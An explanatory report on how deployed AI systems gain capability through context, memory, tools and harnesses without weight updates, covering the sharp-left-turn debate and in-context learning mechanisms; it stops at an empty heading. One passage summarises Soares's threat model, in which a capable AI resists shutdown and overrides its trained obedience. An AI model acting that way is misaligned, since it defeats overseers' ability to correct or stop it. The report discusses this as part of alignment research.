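# Capability gains in deployed AI from context, memory and tools, without further training

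## What can change in a deployed AI while its weights stay fixed?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one fragment at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called *weights*, which the developer sets during training and which normally stay fixed once people start using the model. The system around the model can still improve if the model reads new text, keeps notes, calls other programs or runs inside better software. An assistant that had not seen a company's code on Monday may repair it competently on Tuesday with the same weights.

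Some writers on AI risk compare this kind of improvement to human culture, through which people's abilities grew far faster than their genes changed. How much can a deployed AI system improve through its context, memory, tools and surrounding software, and does one improvement make the next easier? How much does training control what the system acquires in these ways, and do the knowledge and habits from training persist when new material conflicts with them?

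### How training sets the weights

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and each weight is the strength of a connection between two units. An untrained network has more or less random weights and produces gibberish. Developers then adjust the weights in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

The longest stage is *pretraining*. The model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the fragment that really came next, its error, or *loss*, is −ln *p*. At *p* = 0.25 the loss is about 1.39, and at *p* = 0.5 it is about 0.69, so better guesses mean a smaller loss. *Gradient descent* is the procedure that shrinks it. For every weight, the training software works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and then moves each weight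 a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is all the weights together, ∇L is the list of slopes and η is the step size. The software repeats this update over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. The result is a base model with broad knowledge and no particular tendency to be helpful.

Developers then refine the model through *post-training*. They first train it further on chosen examples, and then often use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For programming, the check can simply run the model's code against a set of tests. Developers train models to use tools in much the same way. *Training feedback* is any signal that changes the weights through gradient descent, including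 prediction error, human ratings and task rewards. Training gives the model a *prior*, which is what it would answer or do from its weights alone, and *dispositions*, which are stable tendencies such as honesty or refusing certain requests.

The developer then *deploys* the model, making it available for real use, usually as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Answering a question runs the input through the weights but doesn't change them. If a user corrects a mistake in one conversation, the correction is therefore lost in the next unless something outside the weights stores it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories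 but cannot form new ones. Such a patient can still use written notes, much as a system can store corrections outside the weights.

Developers could in principle keep training a model after every session, but they mostly do not. According to Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, retraining that often is too expensive, and fine-tuning on a handful of recent interactions tends to erode a model's general abilities. Researchers are working on the problem, and the literature survey in *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) covers both methods that update the weights during use and methods that change only the external software. Companies also fine-tune their products between releases. This report excludes both kinds of weight update, and "fixed" means unchanged from one such update to the next.

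### One agent, two days, four channels

An *AI agent* is a system in which a model works in a loop, choosing actions that software carries out. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair its billing program because some invoices are off by a cent. The code is private, and none of it was in the model's training data.

The first channel is *context*, which is all the text and data the model can read while producing an answer. At the start, it holds standing instructions and the request. The agent then opens the project's documentation and finds a rule that the program must round each line of an invoice before adding the lines up. The weights have not changed, but the rule is now in the context and the model's next outputs depend on it. Improvement that comes only from material in the context is called *in-context learning*. It lasts as long as the material stays in the context, which has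 a maximum length.

Opening the documentation required a *tool*, because a language model by itself can only produce text. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Memory tool* describes the steps of each call. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and what to do with it, the application around the model carries out the request, and the result enters the context as text, which the model reads before producing its next request. In the same way, when the agent requests the command that runs the company's tests, the computer runs it and a report that three tests failed enters the context. Any repair the agent makes is saved in the program's files on disk and stays there after the session. *Retrieval* also belongs to this channel, since a search program fetches documents or records from outside the model and places them in its context.

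By evening the agent has fixed two of the three faults. Before the session ends, it writes a short file noting that the tests need a local database running, that rounding happens line by line, and that one fault remains in the discount code. The file is *persistent memory*, a record that a system writes in one session and reads in later ones. The change is stored on disk as ordinary text, which a person can open, correct or delete.

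Each new session begins with an empty context, so a file saved in an earlier session can affect the agent's work only once some part of it is loaded back in. How much carries over depends on the product. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. The software loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the agent's notes, whichever limit comes first, and the agent opens the longer files when it needs them. The notes stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent on another computer starts without them.

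The software that ran the loop, executed the tools and loaded the notes is called the *scaffold* or *harness*, and it can change too. If the company's engineers alter it so that the agent cannot finish until every test passes, they have improved the system without touching the model, the documentation or the notes. The change applies to every session from then on. It also constrains the agent more reliably than a note with the same instruction. Anthropic's documentation describes instruction files and notes as context that the model is not guaranteed to follow. To block an action whatever the model outputs, a user has to set up a hook, which is a command that the software runs at a fixed point.

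Chen and colleagues put most of this in a compact form. They write an agent as π with two subscripts, θ for the weights and *c* for the harness, and they count the system prompt, the memory, the skill files and the control code all as part of *c*. Between tasks the weights stay put and the harness changes by the rule

c_(t+1) = f(c_t, H_t)

where H_t is the record of tasks, attempts and results so far, and f is whatever procedure turns that record into edits. In the billing example f is the agent writing its evening note, and also the engineers rewriting the loop. Other authors cut the field differently. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) sorts agents that improve themselves into those that change their model, memory, tools or workflow, and only the first of those groups alters the weights.

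The channels overlap, since most of what they hold has to pass through the context to have an effect. *Memento-Skills* (2026) argues that if the weights are fixed, all adaptation must come from the input. This is true of the model, but the system as a whole can also improve without any change to the model's input. For example, a scaffold can ask for ten answers, run each against the tests and keep the one that passes.

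### Bringing out an ability and adding one

Suppose the agent's first repair fails because it stopped without running the tests, though it could have run them. Adding a line to the prompt that tells it to test before finishing fixes this, even though the line contains nothing about billing. The prompt brought out an ability the model already had, which is called *elicitation*. If the repair failed because the agent did not know the rounding rule, general encouragement will not reliably help. The agent needs a fact about this company, which the documentation supplies. The system can then do something that the model alone could not. A gain like this is *unshaped* when no training feedback has ever rewarded or corrected its content, as is plainly the case for the private rule of one billing program. Training did shape the model's general skill at reading and applying a rule.

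A rough test for separating the cases is whether the added text contains information that the answer needs and the model lacked. Practitioners often use "elicitation" more loosely. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training, and lists internet access and agent scaffolds among its techniques, as well as better prompts. By the stricter usage, finding the rounding rule on the internet is not elicitation, because the model gains information it did not have. AISI's usage suits its purpose, which is to avoid underestimating what people could do with a model. The protocol cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but that figure combines gains from drawing out existing abilities with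 gains from adding information.

METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, made a related distinction in its testing guidelines. It called a failure "spurious" if a small fix removes it everywhere, as when an agent submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left, and "real" if no obvious fix exists. METR counted a missing date or a missing description of how the tools work as spurious, because that information can go into every prompt. It counted missing facts specific to one task as real limits, because no single piece of text would supply them for all tasks. METR offered these categories as informed guesses that it had not yet tested. Under them, not knowing the rounding rule is a real limit of the model, yet reading one file removes it, so it matters whether a claim about capability concerns the model or the whole system.

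An agent can also have the rule in front of it and still design the fix badly, and neither a better prompt nor another fact corrects this. Such failures seem to be common. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 17 real tasks from three code repositories, in 288 runs that varied how much written guidance about the repository each agent received. The guidance did not measurably change how often the agents succeeded; statistical tests put any effect below 10 to 15 percentage points. The agents mostly failed at designing features, choosing patterns and wiring parts together, and seldom because they lacked a fact that such a file could have supplied. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) likewise found no general rise in success from these files, and running costs rose by more than 20 per cent. The agents did follow the files'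 instructions, so the files were still useful for unusual coding practices, such as the billing program's rounding rule. Agents in both studies could also read the code itself, so the results show the effect of adding a summary, not what happens when the decisive fact is missing from the code.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) uses a harder test, in which a banking agent has to discover the bank's rules by searching roughly 700 policy documents. In published results, leading models solved around 25 per cent of tasks. When the testers put the critical documents straight into the prompt, the best models did better but still solved only about 40 per cent.

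### Level gains and compounding gains

A *level gain* is a one-time rise in capability that does not make the next rise easier. A *compounding gain* helps produce further rises. The note about the local database is a level gain because it saves the billing agent the same few minutes every morning. The gain would compound if the agent wrote a program that helped it find faults, then used that program to write a better one, with each version speeding up work on the next.

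One-off, steady and compounding gains diverge quickly. Suppose an agent completes 10 repairs a day. A single gain of two repairs takes it to 12, where it stays. A gain of one repair in each of 20 rounds takes it to 30. A gain of 10 per cent in each round, applied to whatever the agent can already do, takes it to 10 × 1.1²⁰, or about 67, and the increments keep growing. Steady accumulation is therefore different from compounding, although both produce a rising line at first.

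Gains from scaffolds have often seemed to level off. An engineer at Anthropic reports that work on prompts and harnesses raised Claude's performance well above baseline in two projects, one on visual design and one on long coding tasks, "but both eventually hit ceilings", and further progress required a new design. Some of these gains may also shrink. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached the limit of its context, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that cleared the context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as an example of a harness built on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and such assumptions can become outdated when a better model arrives.

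Memory is the more natural place to look for compounding, since each note could in principle help the agent write the next, but compounding is hard to measure. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes the memory system they tested, ran an agent through the same 97 banking tasks four times, with a memory that persisted between rounds. Success rose as the memory filled, while the agent without memory stayed flat. Because the tasks were the same in every round, the result shows that the system retained its lessons, but not whether early lessons made later ones easier to learn. Showing compounding would require new tasks in each round and a rate of improvement that itself rises.

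## Why compare this with human culture and evolution?

Human culture lets each generation pass on some of what it has learned, so skill builds up outside the genome, much as a deployed system's documents, notes and tools build up outside its weights. Writers on AI risk disagree about how far the resemblance goes. Their argument began with a related worry about how suddenly an AI might become dangerous.

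### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very capable AI, gave the worry its name in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He guesses that some team will eventually build an AI that generalises far beyond its training and masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. In his view, it would probably need no explicit training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection first favouring good rocket engineers.

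He calls the jump a "sharp left turn" because he expects the AI's *alignment*, the match between what it pursues and what its developers want, to fail at the same moment. His main analogy is human desire. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more copies of their genes, and it gave them hunger and lust, which worked well enough in animals that could not reason about reproduction. When humans later became able to reason about it, they kept these desires rather than adopting gene-copying as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

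Soares expects the abilities of AI systems to improve without their alignment keeping pace. He compares general ability to a well that systems slide into, because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. Those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic does. A system's goal can vary freely, and he sees no comparable force that draws it towards the goals its developers intend. A capable system would also have reasons to avoid being shut down whatever its goal was, and he expects those reasons to override the obedient habits that training had added. The argument does not require an AI that redesigns itself, since humans cannot redesign their own minds and are still far more capable than any other animal.

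Soares cites human history as evidence for suddenness. Once humans used machines, the curves for airspeed, altitude and cargo carried by any animal bent sharply upwards. He says he usually hears the reply that culture alone might account for this, but he declines to argue the point.

### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Quintin Pope (2023) argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that culture accounts for all of humans' rapid gain in capabilities. Evolution changes a species' genes slightly with each generation, while each animal's brain learns throughout its life. In most species, what an animal learned is lost when it dies, and only the genetic changes carry over. Humans pass on part of their learning through culture, so the next generation has better material to learn from.

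Pope estimates how much that matters. He supposes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 updates/s × 31.6 million s/year × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

Evolution makes one update in that time. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting culture, then

1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 100,000

and culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution. Both inputs are guesses that Pope means to be conservative. The sum also assumes that one brain update is worth at least one evolutionary update, which he defends by saying that the brain probably learns by a stronger method. There is plenty of room for error. The surviving share would have to fall to about one part in a billion before culture and evolution ran level.

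On this account nothing sudden happened inside the brain. Brains had improved smoothly for a long time, and the improvement mattered little while each death erased the results. The jump came when the results began to add up. An AI developer who wanted to repeat it for the same reasons would, according to Pope, have to do all of the following:

1. Deliberately create an inner learning process whose own objective makes no mention of human values.
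2. Give that process billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process that built it.
3. Let it run without any supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

In humans, the inner process is the brain's learning and the outer process is evolution, which does not intervene when a person learns something that lowers their fitness. Pope compares an AI developer who copied this arrangement to a car maker that used landmines as hubcaps.

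He also argues that the arrangement would be a poor way to gain capability. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and use small models to tune it beforehand. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and Pope doubts that all its tuning runs together used as much as the final run. Researchers had tried nested learning on a smaller scale. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop, and later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of that loop.

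Developers do still discard earlier training, because they train each new model from scratch. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times the computing power of the one before. The arithmetic supports him. If every model uses *r* times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used 1/(*r* − 1) of the newest one's total, which is a third when *r* is 4 and a ninth when *r* is 10. Recovering all of that training would help a little, but nowhere near a billionfold.

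This covers the computing power used in training, but not what a model works out after release, when it handles enormous numbers of tasks and forgets nearly all of them. The later section on how far training reaches discusses whether reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning brings AI nearer to Pope's conditions.

Pope does not rule out fast progress. He names two routes to it: AI systems that contribute to AI research, and AI systems that seek out new training data for themselves. He expects either to be less abrupt than culture was, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be less general. Human abilities became broad, he argues, because science kept widening the range of things people could learn from, so an AI's abilities should broaden only as its data does. (His further claim,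 that existing alignment techniques would survive such gains, comes up again with the evidence on trained dispositions.)

### Full channels and open ones

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, disputed the biology. Animals have many ways other than genes to pass on what they have gained, including imitation, parental teaching, chemical signals and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond similarly when the animal performs a hand action and when it watches one, which suggests that a high-capacity channel for copying behaviour existed long before humans. Kulveit found it odd that, if such channels are so useful and common, a huge gain of this kind should have remained unused during evolution.

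Pope replied that those channels were already roughly full. A full, or *saturated*, channel gives every generation the same fixed advantage. Human culture is an open channel, because what it carries keeps growing. The difference is easy to write down. Let *G* be the useful information that genes add in each generation, *S* the fixed amount that a saturated channel carries, and *K* the amount that an open channel adds per generation. After *n* generations the totals are

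saturated: *Gn* + *S*

open: (*G* + *K*)*n*

The saturated channel raises the total by a fixed amount, while the open one raises the amount added each generation. With *G* = 1, *S* = 1,000 and *K* = 100,000, the saturated total after ten generations is 1,010 and the open total is about a million. After a thousand generations, the totals are 2,000 and about 100 million. The saturated channel gives what the previous section called a level gain. The open one gives at least steady accumulation, and a compounding gain only if *K* itself grows.

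That reply deals with the beaver dams but doesn't explain why the human channel opened, which is much of Kulveit's objection. In his alternative account, culture is a second evolutionary search that runs on many brains at once and never dies. It took off when the average idea began to reach more than one new brain, and it then found one source of advantage after another, such as fire, language and trade. To show why the cause matters, he imagines a world where repeating one exact 128-bit string casts a spell that raises fitness by half. People there might have ample capacity to pass on knowledge but lack the string, and everything would change at once when someone stumbled on it.

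Another commenter objected that without symbolic language, none of the older channels could carry general knowledge of the world. Kulveit thought this supported his case, since language is the sort of invention that can arrive abruptly. He argued that nobody understands the human jump well enough to dismiss it. He did not conclude that AI will make a similar jump, and he shares Pope's scepticism about strong forecasts drawn from evolution.

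He also doubted that AI training leaves so little capability to be gained afterwards. He suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to see whether the information carried over. Persistent memory has since let some systems carry information between chats, though without changing their weights.

### Is the human case evidence at all?

Pope concluded that if we understand why humans made their jump, and the cause is absent from AI development, then evolution gives no reason to expect anything about the pace of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), thought this standard would rule out nearly every historical comparison. He asked readers to imagine that human civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and that people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argued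 that anyone who saw this would worry less about AI, so seeing the opposite must be some reason to worry more.

Pope replied in a comment on Mowshowitz's post. Soares's argument works only if the human jump was likely if general features of learning processes cause such jumps, and unlikely otherwise. Pope thinks the jump was close to certain either way, because culture would have produced it, so it does little to favour one hypothesis over the other.

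Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone starts out 20 per cent confident that general features of learning cause sudden jumps, and thinks the human jump was 95 per cent likely if they do. If the jump was only 5 per cent likely otherwise, Bayes' rule raises that confidence to about 83 per cent. If it was 50 per cent likely otherwise, confidence rises to about 32 per cent, and if it was 95 per cent likely, confidence stays at 20. Pope called Mowshowitz's gradual civilisation practically impossible, which puts him near the 95 per cent case. Mowshowitz is right that the human jump is no evidence at all only if Pope's explanation is certain, but it could still be weak evidence. How weak depends on how well anyone understands the jump, and Kulveit's doubts about that seem reasonable.

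Mowshowitz also argued that none of the three conditions is necessary. The inner process doesn't have to be created deliberately, and it doesn't need billions of times more power as long as it is better at whatever matters. It can also be supervised, if the supervision fails. For example, reproductive success does constrain culture, as when celibate monastic communities kept their own numbers down. But this constraint worked better when culture changed slowly, and it has not kept culture aligned with genetic fitness.

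Pope replied that his list covered only a repeat of the human jump by the same mechanism, not everything that could go wrong. That is fair, but it makes the list less useful for judging other systems. Mowshowitz's looser version is more practical for a deployed AI. A company's coding agent always has some training behind it, so the question is how well that training controls what the agent picks up later.

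Mowshowitz and Pope also disagreed about how closely Pope's two routes to fast progress resemble the cultural mechanism that Pope says AI lacks. Mowshowitz thought both were close to it. He compared AI systems that do AI research to humans working out how to teach other humans, and AI systems that gather their own data to parents choosing what their children learn. Pope rated the resemblance low for research and moderate for data. He added that a fast rise in ability is not by itself a sharp left turn, since Soares's term also requires alignment to fail.

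### What transmission leaves out

Passing knowledge on is only part of what culture does. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes divides progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. Evolution and science do all three. Byrnes criticizes Pope for focusing mostly on how much information a species or a model can transmit, where language models do resemble humans, and neglecting how ideas are generated and selected.

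Selection can rely on outside evidence, such as a failed experiment, or on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, despite having no new data. AI systems could already improve in this open-ended way where a program checks the answer perfectly, as in chess or formal proofs, but law, military strategy and running a business have no such checker. Byrnes quotes and accepts Pope's condition that the system must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. Byrnes adds that discernment can itself improve with practice.

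He therefore rejects the idea that a lack of new data puts a firm limit on how far an AI can go. Some scientists have made far more lasting progress per measurement than others, and the data they need is sometimes already in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

When OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, Byrnes judged that publicly available systems did not combine the three ingredients to any significant degree. A person who discovers that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and a healthy science removes the error from its next textbook. Models could accumulate knowledge only within one context window or during training. The notes that agents now keep between sessions have loosened that restriction, but someone still has to find and remove the wrong ones. Byrnes expected that a system that generated and passed on ideas without a person filtering them would fill up with nonsense,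 and he pointed to the misleading AI-generated pictures that had begun to clutter image searches.

The parts of the comparison also don't match up clearly. If the weights correspond to the genome, then a session is a lifetime and saved notes are culture. But people wrote most pretraining text, so the weights already contain much human culture, and on that reading a new model resembles an educated adult. Neither version fits exactly. Reading a textbook changes a student's brain and makes the next book easier to read, whereas a model's weights stay the same after it reads its own notes.

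In a discussion under Pope's essay, Byrnes argued that learning in the weights can do things that learning in a context window cannot, just as nothing shown to a person for ten minutes would give them a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch. Another participant replied that developers can usually train into the weights whatever a model achieves by reasoning in its context. That may be true, but the gain would then depend on further training.

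### How much does a deployed model throw away?

Pope's argument depends on how much learning each generation lost. A similar loss occurs whenever an AI session ends with nothing saved, and published figures allow a rough estimate of its size. The arithmetic below is this report's own, and half of it rests on an assumption.

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. According to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026), Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month across its products in 2024, 480 trillion in 2025 and more than 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026. Developers of leading models seldom publish how many tokens they pretrain on, so the table uses three guesses for that number. It also assumes a 30-day month.

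| Assumed tokens in one pretraining run | Google's monthly tokens, as a multiple of that run | Time in which Google's products process the same number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 320 | 2¼ hours |
| 30 trillion | about 107 | 6¾ hours |
| 100 trillion | 32 | 22½ hours |

By any of these guesses, Google's systems process as many tokens in a day as were used to pretrain a model, and most of the tokens processed each day never affect its weights.

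Google's monthly token total should be given much less weight as a measure of real use. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, on an earlier total, argued that such counts mostly measure computing effort. An agent, for example, usually sends its whole context through the model again at every step. If the context grows by 1,000 tokens a step for 50 steps, the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 tokens, or 1,275,000, although only 50,000 of them are distinct. Counting the repeats overstates the material by a factor of about 25. Some of the work also comes from requests made by other companies' software. eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) puts that traffic at around 19 billion tokens a minute, which is roughly 820 trillion a month, or a quarter of Google's total if the total includes it.

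A token is also not a unit of learning. During pretraining, each token contributes to an error that moves the weights. During use, a token helps to produce an answer, and most answers, such as the ten-thousandth pancake recipe, contain nothing that a later session would need. If one token in 10,000 were useful enough to keep, a share borrowed from Pope, Google's systems would gain 320 billion tokens a month. That is about 3 per cent of the smallest pretraining run in the table, so matching the run would take two and a half years. But a single sentence can be more useful than a million ordinary ones, as the billing agent's rounding rule was. The estimate therefore shows that deployed models discard a great deal of text, but not how much ability is lost with it. It also isn't comparable to Pope's 100,000, which compares brain updates with generations rather than text with text.

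### Three tests for a culture-like channel

The dispute suggests three tests for whether a channel in a deployed system, such as context, memory or tools, resembles human culture in the respects that matter to Soares and Pope.

Culture gave people abilities that were not in their genes. For the comparison to hold, context, memory or tools must likewise give a model something its weights lack. A prompt that only gets a model to use a skill it already has would not meet this condition. Byrnes's example of mathematicians makes the boundary less clear, because a system can also save a result it worked out for itself. It seems reasonable to count such a result as new if it took hours of computing and the model could not produce it on demand.

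The gains must also accumulate across sessions. This requirement follows from Pope's distinction between full and open channels, and Byrnes's point about selection makes it stricter. A memory store that only gets bigger does not meet it. Later sessions must do better because of what earlier ones left behind, and the gains must continue after the store is full.

Finally, training feedback must not shape what the channel carries. This condition comes from Pope's requirement that the inner process run unsupervised, softened as Mowshowitz proposed. It is most relevant to Soares's worry, since developers teach good behaviour largely through training feedback. The condition is a matter of degree, because training may have taught a model how to take notes without shaping the content of a particular note.

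The billing agent from the previous section shows how the tests separate cases that look alike.

| What the system gains | Adds what the weights lack? | Accumulates across sessions? | Free of training feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt line telling the agent to run the tests | No | No | No: training taught the skill |
| The rounding rule, read from the documentation | Yes | No, unless the agent saves it | Yes, for the rule itself |
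| Notes that the agent corrects and extends every evening | Yes | Yes, if later work improves | Mostly: training shaped the note-taking |
| Fine-tuning on users' conversations between releases | Yes | Yes | No |

Fine-tuning builds up knowledge much as culture does, but every gain passes through the process that developers use to correct the model. The agent's notes come closest to meeting all three tests, so the comparison depends heavily on the evidence about whether they improve later work.

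## How does a model learn from its context?

The billing agent's notes can improve its later work only if the model learns from them when they return to its context. The model's weights don't change while it reads, so anything it learns exists only in its *activations*. These are the temporary numbers it computes during a *forward pass*, one complete run from input to output.

Researchers have mostly studied a simple form of learning from context, in which the context holds a few worked examples followed by a new question. They have two main explanations of why the examples help. One is *task recognition*, in which the examples let the model identify a task it already learned in training. The other is that training has built a general learning procedure into the weights, and each forward pass applies it to the examples. This procedure would allow *task learning*, in which the model learns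 a mapping it did not have before.

### Inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed the task-recognition account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their example prompt for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although "a physicist" would also be true. Xie and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches this skill because a document usually keeps to one subject and format, so a model that identifies the text as a short biography can better predict the next word.

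On this account, the model gives every task it knows a weight:

weight of task ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

P(task) is the task's prior probability, before the model has read any examples. P(examples | task) is the likelihood, or how probable the examples would be if that were the task. The answer is an average of the tasks' predictions, each weighted by the product of these two probabilities.

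Suppose a prompt pairs countries with cities: Turkey with Istanbul, Australia with Sydney, Brazil with São Paulo. The task could be to name the largest city, or to name the capital, with some mistakes in the list. Suppose also that naming capitals is much more common in the training data, so the prior odds on "largest city" are 1 to 99. If each example is five times as likely under "largest city" as under "capital", then each one multiplies those odds by five.

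| Examples read | Odds on "largest city" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/99 ≈ 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 5/99 ≈ 0.05 | 5% |
| 2 | 25/99 ≈ 0.25 | 20% |
| 3 | 125/99 ≈ 1.26 | 56% |
| 5 | 3,125/99 ≈ 31.6 | 97% |

If the next country is Canada, the better guess changes from Ottawa to Toronto at the third example. If the prior odds had been one in a million, the change would have taken nine examples. A task with a prior of zero never gains any weight, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

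Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference can succeed even though prompts look unlike ordinary text. A prompt might jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", for example, which a biography would not do. The evidence inside each example has to outweigh the confusion that these jumps cause. The proof assumes that the prompt's task is among those in the pretraining data, so it does not cover new tasks.

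The experiments used artificial text generated from five "concepts", each a different set of rules for which token tends to follow which. Small models trained on about 10 million tokens of this text became more accurate as the prompts gained more and longer examples. Extra examples did not help on prompts from five new concepts, as expected if the model gives zero prior probability to concepts absent from its training. They also did not help models trained on a single concept, which suggests that a model learns to infer the task only if training makes it necessary.

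The formula is at best an approximation for deployed models. In the same experiments, reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent, whereas the order of independent examples should not matter to an ideal reasoner. Large language models also seem to break the rules of Bayesian inference. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the *martingale property*, which requires that a forecast not change on average when the forecaster only imagines more data. Suppose a model gives a coin a 70 per cent chance of heads, and would move to 75 per cent after seeing heads and 65 per cent after tails. Its average forecast one toss later is 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 65 = 72 per cent, a shift of two percentage points with no new evidence.

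### From copying to a learning algorithm

Most large language models are *transformers*, networks built around an operation called *attention*. For each token, an attention layer scores the relevance of the other tokens available to it and mixes in information from those that score highest. Each layer has several units, called *heads*, that do this in parallel.

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a document contains "invoice 4471" and the word "invoice" appears again later, the head raises the probability of "4471". The mechanism needs two layers, because a head in an earlier layer must first attach to each token a record of the token before it, so that "4471" carries the record "invoice". When "invoice" appears again, the induction head finds the matching record and copies the token that carries it. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What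 Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, report that Catherine Olsson and colleagues saw a language model's in-context learning jump during training and attributed the jump to the formation of these heads.

A model can't answer by copying when the answer isn't in the context. To find out whether a transformer can do more, researchers train one directly on learning problems. They pick a random function, generate examples from it, train the model to predict the next output, and repeat with a new function each time. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this method as learning a learning algorithm. Remembering old answers helps little, so the training mainly rewards a procedure that works on any function of that type.

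Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights to infer linear functions from examples in its context. Each function multiplies 20 inputs by hidden numbers, one per input, and adds up the results. The transformer saw 32 million random functions in training. *Least squares*, the standard statistical method, recovers such a function exactly from 20 noise-free examples. The transformer's error on new functions was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. It could not have done this by recalling training functions, since even the closest of the 32 million would have left an error of about 0.2.

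How could attention do such a thing? von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, the same procedure that developers use to train the weights. Take examples (x_i, y_i) and a rule y = *w*x that starts with *w* = 0. One step on the average squared error gives *w* = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i, where N is the number of examples and η is the step size. The prediction for a new input x is then

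*w*x = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x)

Attention can compute this sum directly. It compares the new input with each earlier input, which gives x_i · x, and adds up the earlier outputs, each scaled in proportion to its comparison. The number *w* belongs to the temporary rule and is not one of the model's trained weights.

Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and η is 0.2. The first layer computes 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. It also replaces the outputs 2 and 4 with the errors that remain, 1 and 2. The second layer repeats the calculation on those errors and adds 1.5, for a total of 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to the true answer, 6.

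The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a one-layer model on random linear problems and found that its weights matched their construction after a simple rescaling. Models with more layers did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant that also adjusts the inputs at each step. When inputs and outputs arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer model performed only one step of gradient descent, because its first layer had to copy each output next to its input. They took this copying as a link to induction heads and saw it as preparation for learning.

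Transformers may also learn from context by methods other than gradient descent. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared trained transformers with several textbook methods. One-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Models with two to four layers resembled *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on large multipliers, and models with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares. A separate small network, trained to read a transformer's activations, could recover the least-squares multipliers from the later layers, so the model appears to compute them as an intermediate step.

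With noise added to the examples, the large models matched the best possible Bayesian predictor. This makes the two accounts less opposed than they first seem. A Bayesian predictor that gives some prior probability to every linear function can "recognise" one that never occurred in training, which amounts to learning it from the examples. The important factor is how wide a range of tasks the prior covers.

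### Learning from rewards

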